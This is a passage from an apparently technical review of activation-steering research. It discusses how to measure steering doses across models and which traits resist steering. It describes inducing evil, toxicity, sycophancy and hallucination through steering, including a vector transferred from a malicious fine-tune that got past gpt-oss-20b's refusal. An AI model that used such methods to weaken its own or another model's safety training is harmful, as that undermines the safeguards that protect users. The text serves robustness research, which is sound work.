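Selective steering makes the dose harder to define, though, because it pushes hardest where the activation is furthest from the boundary. A model that starts further away receives a larger push, so two models at the same setting may receive very different amounts of steering. A researcher who used selective steering to measure robustness would have to record the average length of the push over all tokens, including those that received none. They would also have to use the same method on both models, because a gentler method raises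 W even when the model's character has not changed.

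## Comparing steering doses across models

Within one model, the unit of dose hardly matters, because it cancels when one dose is divided by another. Pinto relied on this and compared only the ratio of each model's agent dose to its chat dose. The robustness proposal requires comparing doses across models, where the unit does matter, because a coefficient of 5 can steer one model strongly and have no detectable effect on another.

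### Why raw coefficients have no common unit

The effect of a push of length α|v| depends on the length of the residual stream vector it is added to. If |v| is 5 and α is 2, the push has length 10. That is 20 per cent of the residual stream's length in a model where that length is 50, but only 2 per cent in a model where it is 500. After layer normalisation, the push in the next layer's input is roughly ten times as large in the first model as in the second.

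The effect of a steering vector also depends on the layer where it is added. The residual stream's norm usually grows from layer to layer, so a vector added with a fixed coefficient is smaller relative to the stream at a late layer than at an early one. A vector added late also passes through fewer layers. Layer normalisation usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, so a model may amplify one direction and shrink another before the next layer uses them.

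Published coefficients vary widely. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B toward emotions and literary styles. They took their directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features, each with its own direction. They used coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma, and put the difference at a factor of 75 to 100.

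The gap is more likely to come from Gemma's much longer residual stream vectors than from the scaling convention to which they mainly attribute it. Pinto's half-maximal doses for another Gemma model were also in the thousands, while no other model's exceeded 40. Under the scaling convention, every feature direction in the Gemma autoencoder has length one, while the lengths in the Llama autoencoder range from 0.87 to 2.14. But the formula they give divides each direction by its length first, so the length of the push equals the coefficient in both models. Even without that division, a Llama coefficient of 10 would give a push of length 8.7 to 21.4, so the convention would account for a factor of about two at most, which is only a little of the gap.

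Comparing coefficients can mislead even within one model family. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, computed mean-difference vectors for five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The vector's length ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the residual stream's length, with no clear relation to model size. A coefficient of 1 therefore added a vector more than twice as large, relative to the residual stream, in one model as in another.

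### Five candidate units

**Fraction of the residual stream.** Relative strength is

ρ = α|v| / R

where R is the typical length of the residual stream at the steered layer. It is cheap to compute and doesn't depend on the trait. There are two ways to choose R. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, averaged the length at the last token of 10,000 web documents. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, instead scaled the push to the length of each token's own activation. Under the first method, a token whose activation is half the average length receives twice the intended relative push. Under the second, every token gets the same relative push, and a push of 0.2 at right angles to the activation always turns it by about 11 degrees.

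Relative strength also doesn't account for how many tokens are steered. Yu and colleagues steered only the last token of the prompt, whereas much of the work on persona vectors steers every token of the response. A ρ of 0.2 is a much larger intervention in the second case.

**Multiples of the observed contrast.** This unit divides the push by the distance between the average trait-showing activation μ₁ and the average comparison activation μ₀:

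k = α|v| / |μ₁ − μ₀|

If v is the raw difference of means, k equals α. A dose of 1 moves the average neutral activation to the average trait-showing activation.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) used this unit when steering Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, to be more likely to declare earthquake-damaged buildings unsafe. The steering vector was the fear contrast, which is the difference between the model's activations for frightening and neutral scenes. At the three layers where Zhou computed it, the residual stream had an average length of about 244 to 391 and the fear contrast had a length of 33 to 59. One unit of residual length is therefore about seven times one unit of contrast length. Zhou chose the contrast as the unit because adding a vector as long as the residual stream would have produced degenerate text.

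A sevenfold difference between units is a problem only because it varies between models. In the Qwen3 models, the range of 12 to 27 per cent corresponds to conversion factors from about 8 down to about 4, so two of those models could have the same threshold dose in contrasts and differ twofold in relative strength.

A dose of one contrast can impair a model's performance, even though it sounds like a natural amount. When Zhou raised the dose from 0 to 1, the share of images that the model labelled as frightening rose only from 5 to 18 per cent, while its balanced accuracy at recognising four emotional classes fell from 61 to 34 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This happened perhaps partly because Zhou measured the contrast at a single token but steered throughout the prompt and the answer. Zhou settled on half a contrast, about 7 per cent of the residual length.

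The length of the contrast also depends on how fully the model showed the trait when the researcher extracted the vector. A model that only half complies with an instruction to be evil produces a short contrast. An ordinary steering dose then equals many multiples of that length, which makes the model look robust. The partial compliance might reflect good character or a poor ability to follow instructions.

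**Standard deviations of natural activity.** Activations vary along the steering direction even in ordinary text. If σ is the standard deviation of that variation, the dose is

z = α|v| / σ

Measuring a steering dose in standard deviations shows how unusual the steered activation is for the model. Yu and colleagues used the same scale to measure how well their vectors separated Reddit posts about moral concerns from comparison texts. In base models, which have had no instruction tuning, the separation at the best layer was 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The two kinds of text therefore overlapped heavily, and a steering dose of 2 standard deviations would be much larger than the usual difference between them.

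Doses measured in z may be misleading because σ may depend on character. A model that is consistently kind might vary little along the malice direction, which would make σ small and the dose large. The model would then seem robust partly because of its ordinary behaviour, and not only because it resists steering. Two models also need to process the same text for their values of σ to be comparable.

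**Change in the output distribution.** The dose could instead be the amount by which steering changes the model's predictions. KL divergence measures this as

D = Σ p₀(z)·log[p₀(z)/p_α(z)]

where p₀(z) and p_α(z) are the probabilities of the next token z before and after steering, and the researcher averages D over many prompts. In the simple theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, D is about ½α²Var(M) for small doses, where M is the steering vector's effect on each word's log-probability. The square root of 2D is therefore the better unit, because it grows in proportion to α.

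The prompts have to be unrelated to the trait, as they were when Raj used KL divergence to match control vectors. On prompts about the trait, D would include the change in behaviour that the researcher wants to explain. D also makes a more confident model seem to have received a smaller dose, even when steering moved its log-odds just as far. For example, if steering shifts the log-odds between two possible tokens by 1, D is 0.12 when the tokens were equally likely before steering, but only 0.007 when one had a probability of 99 per cent and steering favours the other.

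**Length relative to a random push.** The last unit compares the steering vector with random vectors in the same model:

u = (length of the push at the trait's threshold) / (length at which random vectors cause a fixed disturbance)

The disturbance might be a set value of D on neutral prompts. The usable-range ratio is similar, but its denominator is the steering vector's own breaking point. Basing the denominator on random vectors instead corrects for a model that is sensitive to steering in any direction.

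Dividing lengths is more reliable than dividing effects, because a random vector's effect can be close to zero, and dividing by a number that small can give almost any ratio. Most studies already report the effect of a random vector at one dose, so the ratio of effects is easy to compute. In Zhou's test on new images, the fear vector raised the share of "fear" answers by 46 points and a random vector of equal length raised it by 9, a ratio of about 5. But on the building task the random vector had no significant effect, so the ratio would be unreliable.

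An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Malice appears in model A at a push of length 20 and in model B at a push of length 150. The typical residual length is 100 in A and 1,000 in B, the contrast is 20 in A and 100 in B, and the standard deviation is 8 in A and 75 in B. Random vectors cause the fixed disturbance at a length of 60 in A and 300 in B.

| Unit | Model A | Model B | Looks more robust |
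|---|---|---|---|
| Raw length | 20 | 150 | B |
| Fraction of the residual stream | 0.20 | 0.15 | A |
| Multiples of the contrast | 1.0 | 1.5 | B |
| Standard deviations | 2.5 | 2.0 | A |
| Relative to a random push | 0.33 | 0.50 | B |

Relative strength is the best default because it doesn't require deciding what counts as the trait. But researchers can calculate the contrast and the standard deviation from activations recorded without generating any new steered text, so they should usually report all three. If the three measures rank the models' robustness differently, the ranking is an artefact of the unit.

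### Moral judgement in fourteen models

Yu and colleagues applied relative strength to seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The models came from four families: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion), Qwen3 (30 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They wanted to know how models represent the five concerns of moral foundations theory, a psychological account that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

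For each concern, the researchers collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios, such as a stranger mocking someone on a train. They subtracted the model's average activation for breaches of ordinary social convention from its average for these scenarios, and scaled the result to length one. They gave every model a moral questionnaire at seven relative steering strengths from −0.20 to 0.20. The score was the average rating on a five-point scale, weighted by the probability the model gave each option, so it required no judge or generated text.

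Ratings rose in nearly a straight line with the dose. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, a line explained at least 90 per cent of the variation and sloped in the expected direction. Both exceptions were in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model. The effects were modest, however. In instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which had a slope of 1.42, the largest dose raised the rating by about 0.28 points.

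Instruction tuning changed the slopes in opposite directions. It made the Llama 8B and Mistral models more responsive and all four Qwen models less so, by a factor of about two to four. Taken at face value, this would mean that Qwen's tuning entrenched its moral outlook while Llama's and Mistral's loosened it. The layers tell against such a simple reading. Yu and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each model, and their tests of general knowledge list one steering layer per model:

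| Model | Layer, base | Layer, instruction-tuned | Slope after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 14 | Rose from 0.41 to 1.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 31 | 11 | Rose from 0.13 to 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 3 | Fell by a factor of about 2 to 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 15 | Fell by a factor of about 2 to 4 |

The change of layer matters because the slope per unit of relative strength equals the slope per unit of length multiplied by R, and R tends to grow with depth. Yu and colleagues warn that this inflates slopes at deep layers, so they chose layers by the slope per unit of length. But the same inflation affects their comparison of a base model steered at one depth with a tuned model steered at another. If Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream is three times as long at layer 18 as at layer 3, the base model would have three times the slope even if both versions responded equally to a push of the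 same length, and this alone could produce the reported drop.

Mistral's base version was steered near the end of the model, which should have inflated its slope, yet the slope was tiny. Its steering vector may have been poor. In a follow-up test, Yu and colleagues steered each model from authority toward care and measured six outcomes on a separate questionnaire about values, plus one question about political ideology. Across all 14 models, 76 per cent of the results on values went in the direction that moral psychology predicts, but ideology did so in only 4 models. In base Mistral, all seven outcomes went in the opposite direction.

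Llama-3.1-8B offers the cleanest of these comparisons because the listed layer is the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning made the model's questionnaire answers about 3.5 times as responsive to steering of the same relative strength. But the vectors represent moral concerns, so this is not direct evidence about how easily the model would turn malicious.

Yu and colleagues based the dose limit of 0.20 on a test of how much steering reduces accuracy. They gave 11 of the models 2,000 MMLU questions at relative strengths up to 0.40 in both directions. Up to 0.20, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points, and nine lost less than one. At 0.40, the worst loss was 5.2 points, in base Qwen2.5-7B. Its instruction-tuned version lost nothing at any dose. Yu and colleagues suggest that tuning creates more redundant representations, which a single steering vector disturbs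 less. However, the tuned version was steered at layer 3 and the base version at layer 18, so depth could also explain the difference. The tuned Qwen3 model was stable too, but it scored only 26 per cent without steering, close to guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

The limit also depends on the steering method. When Yu and colleagues built their steering directions from ten sparse-autoencoder features, a relative strength of 0.20 lowered the score of instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B by about 3.4 points, compared with at most 0.6 for the ordinary vectors. The test also steered only one token and checked a single answer, so a researcher who steers every token of a long answer can't assume that 0.20 is safe.

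### What an audit of seventeen models changed

Wu and colleagues examined how much the apparent differences between models depend on the measurement procedure. They studied 17 models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Their steering vectors represented concepts such as Paris, Einstein or freedom, which are simpler than character traits but raise the same measurement problems.

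The first comparison used a common procedure: a raw mean-difference vector, a raw coefficient, a fixed layer, and the probability of the target word's first token as the score. Under this procedure, the effect of steering grew steadily with model size across the five Qwen3 models. A researcher might have reported that larger models are easier to steer.

They then standardised four choices:

- They selected the layer and the strength on some concepts and measured the effect on others.
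- They scaled every vector to length one and stated the dose as a fraction of the residual length.
- They required a vector for Paris to raise the probability of Paris words relative to Tokyo words, the Tokyo vector to reverse this, and random vectors to do neither.
- They compared the scores with those of meaningless control concepts and gave confidence intervals.

With these choices, steering clearly changed the log-probability of the target words relative to the control words at every model size. This effect grew by an estimated 0.31 with each doubling of model size, but the trend was not significant (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73).

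A second apparent difference between the models also disappeared when Wu and colleagues selected the layer and strength on separate concepts. With the layer fixed two-thirds of the way through the model and a steering vector equal in norm to the residual stream, the share of concepts that passed all the tests appeared to decline with model size: 50, 88, 25, 50 and 25 per cent, from the smallest model to the largest. With the selected settings, the shares were 71, 100, 79, 79 and 75 per cent. Steering worked best about 80 per cent of the way through every model, so the fixed layer had been too shallow for all of them.

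Wu and colleagues also tested all four combinations of raw or relative doses with fixed or selected settings, this time always using the stricter score. None showed a significant trend, not even raw doses at fixed settings. Changing the score was therefore enough to remove the original trend, so raw units alone did not produce it.

"Remove" is also a strong way to describe the corrections' effect on the trend. The estimated trend was 0.22 per doubling with raw doses at fixed settings, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62, and 0.31 in the corrected analysis. The corrections made the trend uncertain but did not make it smaller. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that ruling out a trend of about 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

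The range of doses raises another doubt. The main search ran from 25 to 400 per cent of the residual length. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B, the Paris vector produced a fluent story set near the Eiffel Tower at 20 per cent, but at 35 per cent the text collapsed into repetitions of "Parisian". Much of the search may therefore have used doses at which the models could no longer write coherently, even though a log-probability score can still be high at those doses.

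Wu and colleagues ran their largest models in compressed form to save memory, a possible confound that turned out not to matter. For Qwen3-32B, the effect was 4.9 in the compressed version and 4.3 in the ordinary version, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### Equal length, unequal effect

Large differences between models remained after all these corrections. Among models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the steering effect was 21.0 in Gemma 2, 13.2 in Qwen3, 11.0 in Llama 3.1 and 7.0 in Ministral. These figures are how far each model moved at its own best setting, so they are closer to efficacy than to potency and don't give a threshold dose. Still, if models differ threefold in how far they can be steered toward Paris, a threefold difference for malice is weak evidence about character. Wu and colleagues say that scaling by residual length does not guarantee "equal functional dose".

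The linear approximation shows why. For a trait with margin m and sensitivity |g| per unit length, and a steering vector at cosine c to the effective direction, the threshold in relative units is

ρ* = m / (R|g|c)

Dividing the steering dose by the residual length makes two models comparable only if R|g|, the sensitivity to a push of a given relative size, is the same in both. Suppose two models both have a margin of 4 and a cosine of 0.5, but R|g| is 40 in the first and 80 in the second. Their thresholds are then 0.20 and 0.10, so the first looks twice as robust, even though both start equally far from the behaviour and their steering vectors are equally good.

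Redundancy is one source of such differences. If several layers each compute whether a request is harmful, a push at one layer leaves the others intact, and the behaviour may not change until the push is large. A model that computes this only once would change with a smaller push. Another source is how much a model's activations normally vary along the steering direction. A push of 10 per cent may stay within the normal range of a model whose activations vary widely, but go far outside it in one whose activations barely vary.

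The vectors may also differ in quality, even when a researcher builds them the same way. Xenos and colleagues deliberately drew about 90 per cent of their extraction examples from one group of topics. The resulting vector pointed mostly toward the topic, with a cosine of 0.85, and its steering score fell by 46 per cent. If one model represents topic more strongly than another, the same slightly unbalanced data could yield a good vector for one and a poor vector for the other.

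Whether a unit should correct for all this depends on what robustness means. Redundancy arguably helps entrench a trait, since a value that a model computes in several places is harder to dislodge. A unit based on the model's output, such as KL divergence, can remove some of that resistance along with the differences in scale. Relative strength keeps the resistance, but also keeps any general insensitivity unrelated to the trait.

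A partial solution is to calibrate each model on behaviours that have nothing to do with character. A researcher could steer both models toward a dozen neutral targets, such as mentioning the sea or writing in short sentences, and divide each model's threshold for malice by its median threshold for these. If model B needs twice the dose both for malice and for mentioning the sea, its resistance is probably not specific to malice. But the neutral targets must be similar in kind to the trait. In Qwen3-8B, Wu and colleagues found an average effect of 20.4 for objects but only 7.5 for abstract concepts. Malice is an abstract concept, so calibrating it against objects would make almost any model look resistant to it.

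### Models with a common base

The safest comparison is between two checkpoints fine-tuned from the same base model. They have the same number of layers, width and vocabulary, and if the fine-tuning was light, their residual lengths and sensitivity to random pushes should also be similar. The researcher can add the same vector at the same layer to both, so most errors in its direction affect both doses. Many of the terms that differ between Llama and Gemma then nearly cancel, much as they do between two settings of a single model.

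They don't cancel completely. Instruction tuning is heavy training, and in the study by Yu and colleagues it changed how well the moral vectors at a fixed layer separated Reddit posts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the separation for care grew by 0.35 standard deviations. In Qwen2.5-7B, it shrank for all five concerns, by 0.09 to 0.34. The best steering layer also moved in three of the four pairs in the table above. So a vector may not mean the same thing before and after training, even if the architecture is unchanged.

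A vector taken from the base model may fit later checkpoints less and less well. In the OLMo comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, evil became harder to induce after preference optimization. The model's character may have become firmer, or the direction that produces evil may have rotated away from the old vector. A steady loss of fit can't fully explain the results, since evil had seemed to become easier to induce at the previous stage.

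Extracting a vector from each checkpoint and testing both vectors in both models helps to separate the two explanations. These are invented threshold doses, in units of relative strength:

| Vector extracted from | Dose in checkpoint A | Dose in checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Checkpoint B | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Judged by A's vector alone, B looks 80 per cent more robust than A, but judged by B's vector alone, A looks more robust. Each model needs a smaller dose of its own vector than of the other's, so the difference mostly reflects how well the vector fits the model. The two models' smallest doses, 0.10 and 0.12, are close. The case that B has a firmer character would be much stronger if B had needed a larger dose than A with each vector and its smallest dose had been clearly larger than A's.

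Residual length can also change in training, so the researcher should measure R in both checkpoints and check that the ranking is the same in absolute length and in relative strength. The prompts also have to match. An instruction-tuned model is trained with special markers around each message, which a base model hasn't learned to use, so the same prompt may be normal input for one and strange for the other. Comparing two instruction-tuned siblings avoids this problem.

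Fine-tuning might also make a model less responsive to steering regardless of what is in the training data. A researcher who trains one copy of a model to have firmer values can check for this by training another copy for just as long on neutral text. If it takes a dose of 0.12 to break candour in the original, 0.17 in the neutral copy and 0.18 in the copy with firmer values, most of the apparent gain in robustness came from fine-tuning itself rather than the new values.

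## Which traits yield to steering and which do not

Comparing traits within one model avoids most of the trouble with units, although each trait still has its own vector. Zeng and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind. They steered Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b toward 53 traits and sorted the traits by how each model responded. Of these traits, 17 concern behavior as a therapist, 19 general style and personality, 8 teaching young children, and 9 working as an agent.

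### The map of 53 traits

For each trait, they added a mean-difference vector at coefficients from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, at five to seven layers. The baseline B is the average trait expression score without steering. The gain Δ is the score at 2.5 minus the score at 0, averaged over all the layers tested. The labels follow from these two numbers:

- A trait is natural if B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10.
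- It is steerable if B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, with scores rising with the dose in at least one layer.
- It is intractable if B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if the method yields no usable vector.

The counts below are in the order steerable / natural / intractable.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
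| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

Exaggerated styles gained most. Hyperbole gained the most in both models, rising 42 points in Qwen and 46 in gpt-oss-20b. Impoliteness and hallucination were also near the top in Qwen, as were playfulness and sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b. The general row for gpt-oss-20b omits evil because the model refused to supply the examples.

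A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 therapist traits desirable. Six of the seven were natural in both models. The seventh, an exploratory stance (a preference for open questions over quick conclusions), was not, and the psychologist thought it desirable only in moderation. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural. The agreement on 16 of 17 traits is good evidence that the models' default manner is close to what this one expert wants from a therapist, but it does not show how robust that manner is.

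Zeng and colleagues also checked whether the labels depend on the exact cutoffs. Moving the gain cutoff to 5 or 15 changed at most ten labels per model. Moving the baseline cutoff to 65 or 75 reportedly changed none. This is puzzling, because five Qwen traits and one gpt-oss trait have baselines within five points of 70, and under the rules as written, each should change or lose its label when the cutoff passes its baseline. Four Qwen traits and five gpt-oss traits also break the baseline rule, because they are labeled natural with baselines below 70. The researchers seem to have used the gain to decide the doubtful cases.

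### Why a natural trait may not be entrenched

Steering hardly moved the natural traits, but this doesn't show that they are entrenched, because the steering pushed toward traits the model already showed. Scores are capped at 100, so a trait that scores above 90 unsteered can't gain more than 10 points. It therefore meets the gain condition even if the model could easily lose the trait.

The limit also distorts gains at lower baselines. Suppose steering raises one trait from 85 to 94 and another from 10 to 22. The first gains 9 points and counts as natural, while the second gains 12 and counts as steerable. If the scores are treated as percentages, the first trait's log-odds rise by 1.02 and the second's by 0.93, so the "natural" trait moves slightly further.

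A trait's label mostly reflects its unsteered score. To save computing time, Zeng and colleagues propose a quick screen that calls a trait natural if its unsteered score is at least 70 and steerable otherwise, unless the model refuses to supply examples. The screen reproduced 49 of 53 labels for Qwen and 46 of 52 for gpt-oss, so the full sweep added little to what the unsteered scores had already shown. Those scores also depend on the questions used to measure them. For example, one of the questions for humour is "Tell me a joke," which asks for the trait directly.

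Humour also shows that a natural trait can move a long way. When Zeng and colleagues steered gpt-oss toward humour, its humour score fell by 27.4 points. Humour still counts as natural because the rule only requires a gain below 10. Emotional containment, the ability to stay calm when a patient is distressed, fell by 15.4 points. The vectors may have been poor or the answers may have broken down, but neither drop is a sign of stability.

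Two other choices make the gain a poor measure of resistance. The gain is an average over layers, so a trait that rises by 45 points at one layer and not at all at four others has a gain of only 9. A robustness test would use the layer where steering works best. The rules also set no minimum for coherence. Evil counts as steerable in Qwen3-8B, although Jin and colleagues could not raise its score above 3.3 in coherent text with the same kind of vector. Incoherent text may explain the difference, though the layers and judges also differed.

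The study's own results suggest that some natural traits yield easily to steering toward their opposites. This table pairs three of Qwen's natural traits with their rough opposites.

| Natural trait | Gain when steered toward it | Rough opposite | Gain when steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful | −1.6 | Impolite | 40.8 |
| Trustworthy | 0.1 | Hallucinating | 38.6 |
| Emotionally contained | −0.4 | Enmeshed with the user | 36.6 |

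The traits in each pair are only loosely matched. For example, the questions about respect come from imaginary schoolchildren, while those about impoliteness do not. Some of the hallucination may also come from damage to the model. Still, the fourth column suggests that Qwen's courtesy is one of the easiest traits to change, even though the second column alone would suggest that steering cannot change it.

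### Steering away from a trait

To test whether a natural trait is entrenched, a researcher has to start from its high score and steer the model away from it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically sweep negative coefficients. Such a sweep would have to report the smallest relative strength, at the most effective layer, that brings the score below a preset level. It should also report the unsteered score, because a trait that starts at 95 has to drop further to reach that level than one that starts at 72. If the text becomes incoherent before the score drops that far, we know only that the threshold for that vector is higher than the last strength that gave usable text.

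Norm-matched random controls matter even more when steering a trait down than when steering it up. Nearly any damage to the model lowers its score on a good trait, since a garbled answer is neither patient nor empathetic. A fall in empathy from 90 to 40 means little unless a random vector of the same length leaves the score near 90. Zeng and colleagues ran no random or label-shuffled controls in either direction.

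The researcher should also measure what replaces the trait. An empathy score of 20 could come from a cruel answer or from a brief factual one, and only the cruel answer suggests that the model has lost its good will. Having the judge score coldness as well would help. Subtracting the empathy vector may not be the most efficient way to produce coldness, so the researcher should run a separate sweep with a vector built from cold answers.

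### When two vectors compete

Zeng and colleagues came closer to testing entrenchment by steering Qwen toward two traits at once. For each of the 171 pairs of general traits, they added both vectors at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5 and compared each trait's score with its best score when steered alone. Both traits "held" if they scored at least 50 and neither fell by more than 20 points. One "dominated" if it scored at least 50 while the other fell by more than 20 points. Both "collapsed" if each fell by more than 20 points.

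| Pair | Number | Both held | One dominated | Both collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Only pairs of steerable traits collapsed together. In the mixed pairs where one trait dominated, Zeng and colleagues describe the natural trait as an anchor that held while the other gave way.

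This is some evidence that natural traits withstand competition, but it is weaker than 51 pairs without a collapse would suggest. All 51 pairs draw on the same three natural traits. One of them is loquaciousness, and a model that rambles incoherently can still seem loquacious. Each natural trait also had its own vector supporting it throughout, so the test doesn't show how the trait would hold up against an opposing vector alone.

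The collapses may be partly due to the length of the combined steering vector. The vectors in the collapsed pairs had an average cosine of 0.24, and adding two vectors of equal length at that angle produces one 57 per cent longer than either. Zeng and colleagues could have tested this explanation by replacing one vector in each pair with a random vector that gives the same combined length. If the remaining trait still collapsed, the second trait would not be the cause.

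### Unmeasured is not the same as resistant

The label "intractable" covers two very different outcomes. Either researchers add a vector and the trait does not appear, or, as with evil in gpt-oss-20b, they have no vector to add.

Zeng and colleagues then took a vector from a related model that had been fine-tuned and would write malicious answers. Applying it to the original model raised the mean evil score to as much as 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. The largest possible standard deviation for that mean is 48.6, which would require every answer to score either 0 or 100, so most answers must have scored near one extreme or the other. Some of the low scores came from refusals that reappeared in the model's written reasoning.

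For a distribution like this, the share of answers above a preset level is more informative than the mean. The 61.6 figure is also the highest from many combinations of layer and coefficient, and gpt-oss-20b itself was the judge. Still, the result shows that the missing vector was not evidence of resistance to steering. The refusal showed that the model resists an instruction to be evil, which is a different pressure. A table of threshold doses should list a failed extraction as a missing value. If a trait survives up to the coherence floor, the table should give the dose reached there as a lower bound for the vector used.

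Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that how readily a model produces examples of a trait poorly predicts how well the resulting vector steers. They used three kinds of prompt to get evil text from the base version of OLMo-3-7B.

| Prompt used for extraction | Pairs that passed the filter | Average rise in evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a character | 72% | 12.8 |
| Story | 28% | 12.2 |
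| Dialogue | 14% | 9.9 |

The story prompts produced fewer than half as many usable pairs as the descriptions, but their vector worked almost as well. The vectors also differed from one another, with all cosines between them below 0.5. This is only an indirect parallel to gpt-oss, because a base model fails to supply examples for different reasons than a model that refuses.

### Does safety training raise the dose?

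Safety training should make a model harder to steer toward the behaviour the training suppresses. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) report results that fit this expectation in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They steered thirteen models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used mean-difference vectors for toxicity, sentiment, readability and topic, with coefficients from −5 to 5.

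Sentiment, readability and topic changed easily. Toxicity typically appeared only at coefficients above 2, where the summaries were already breaking down, often into repeated insults. In Llama-3.2-1B at a coefficient of 2, average sentiment rose from −0.08 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average toxicity reached only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Braun and colleagues attribute the resistance to safety training.

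That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing the models with versions that lacked safety training. News summaries rarely contain insults, so steering toward toxicity would have to overcome a large margin in almost any model. The toxicity vector may also have been unusually disruptive, since it noticeably damaged summaries at coefficients just above 1, where the sentiment vector did much less harm. A vector that is longer or points in a poorly chosen direction could cause such damage even in a model without safety training.

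In Llama-3.2-3B, moderate steering coefficients raised toxicity strongly only when the researchers also added a prompt asking for toxic language, and the text did not break down completely. The prompt and the vector may each supply part of the push needed to produce toxic text. If so, a high threshold dose under a neutral prompt would not guarantee that the model will avoid the behaviour when a user also asks for it.

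Steering away from toxicity produced no measurable change because the unsteered summaries contained almost no toxic content. This is the reverse of the ceiling problem, since a score that starts near zero has almost no room to fall, even when strong steering visibly degrades the text.

Comparing one model at successive stages of training gives better evidence. In OLMo-3-7B, supervised fine-tuning reduced only the effect of the impoliteness vector, which makes sense if the example answers were polite. The next stage, direct preference optimization, reduced the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced the effects only slightly more. The dose of the evil vector was 50 per cent of the typical activation length in the base model and 55 per cent in the final model, so a smaller dose can't explain the weaker effect.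 But the comparison uses only one dose per model, so it can't show whether a larger dose would have restored the effect.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the work on Apertus-8B, another open model. Post-training seemed to reduce the effects of steering less than in OLMo, except for the evil trait, where most vectors from earlier in pretraining lost nearly all their effect. But the researchers had chosen new steering strengths for the post-trained model to keep its text coherent, and these follow the same pattern as the results, so they may explain some of the differences.

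| Trait | Dose in late base checkpoints | Dose in post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Sycophantic | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Impolite | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Evil, the one trait that seemed strongly suppressed, received a smaller push after post-training than before, while sycophancy and impoliteness received pushes 2.5 and 4.7 times as large as before. The apparent difference between traits could therefore come largely from the size of the pushes. Evil vectors from later in pretraining also worked better on the post-trained model than earlier ones did with the same size of push, so some of the apparent resistance probably came from a poor fit between the older vectors and the newer model.

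*AntiPaSTO* (2026) introduces a different way of steering honesty and tests it on the same OLMo-3 family. The score for successful steering fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.6 after preference optimization and 0.3 in the final instruction-tuned model. In the branch trained for extended reasoning, the score fell from 4.2 to 1.2 after preference optimization but rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning. The base model scored zero, possibly because it does not follow instructions well enough for the method. All these effects are small, so the ranking of the stages is uncertain.

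If the drop after preference optimization is real, it is less clear that safety training specifically affects the behaviours it is meant to suppress, because honesty, which is not one of them, also became harder to steer. Preference optimization may make a model less responsive to steering in general. Instruction tuning made the Qwen models less responsive to steering on moral judgement, but it did not do so for Llama or Mistral. A researcher could test for a general effect by calibrating on neutral targets, as described earlier, using a style about as rare as toxicity in the model's ordinary output, such as archaic English.

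## Models that correct themselves while being steered

A trait can have a high threshold dose because steering barely affects the model's computation, or because steering changes the answer and the model then corrects it, for example by starting badly and beginning again. Insensitivity protects the trait from the first word of the answer onward, but the model may be just as insensitive to steering toward a neutral topic. Correction helps little in a one-word answer or a tool call, where the model has little room to revise. It also requires the model to recognize a bad answer, which may reflect general skill more than values.

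### Restarts under steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering the models toward unrelated topics, such as culinary terms. They steered by boosting a sparse-autoencoder feature at every generated token. They call it endogenous steering resistance when a model recovers while still being steered.

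Features differ in strength, so the researchers calibrated the boost for each one separately, aiming for a level at which the model's first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance. Without steering, the averages were 88 to 92. A judge model split a response into attempts wherever the text explicitly started again, with words like "wait, that's not right". A response counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

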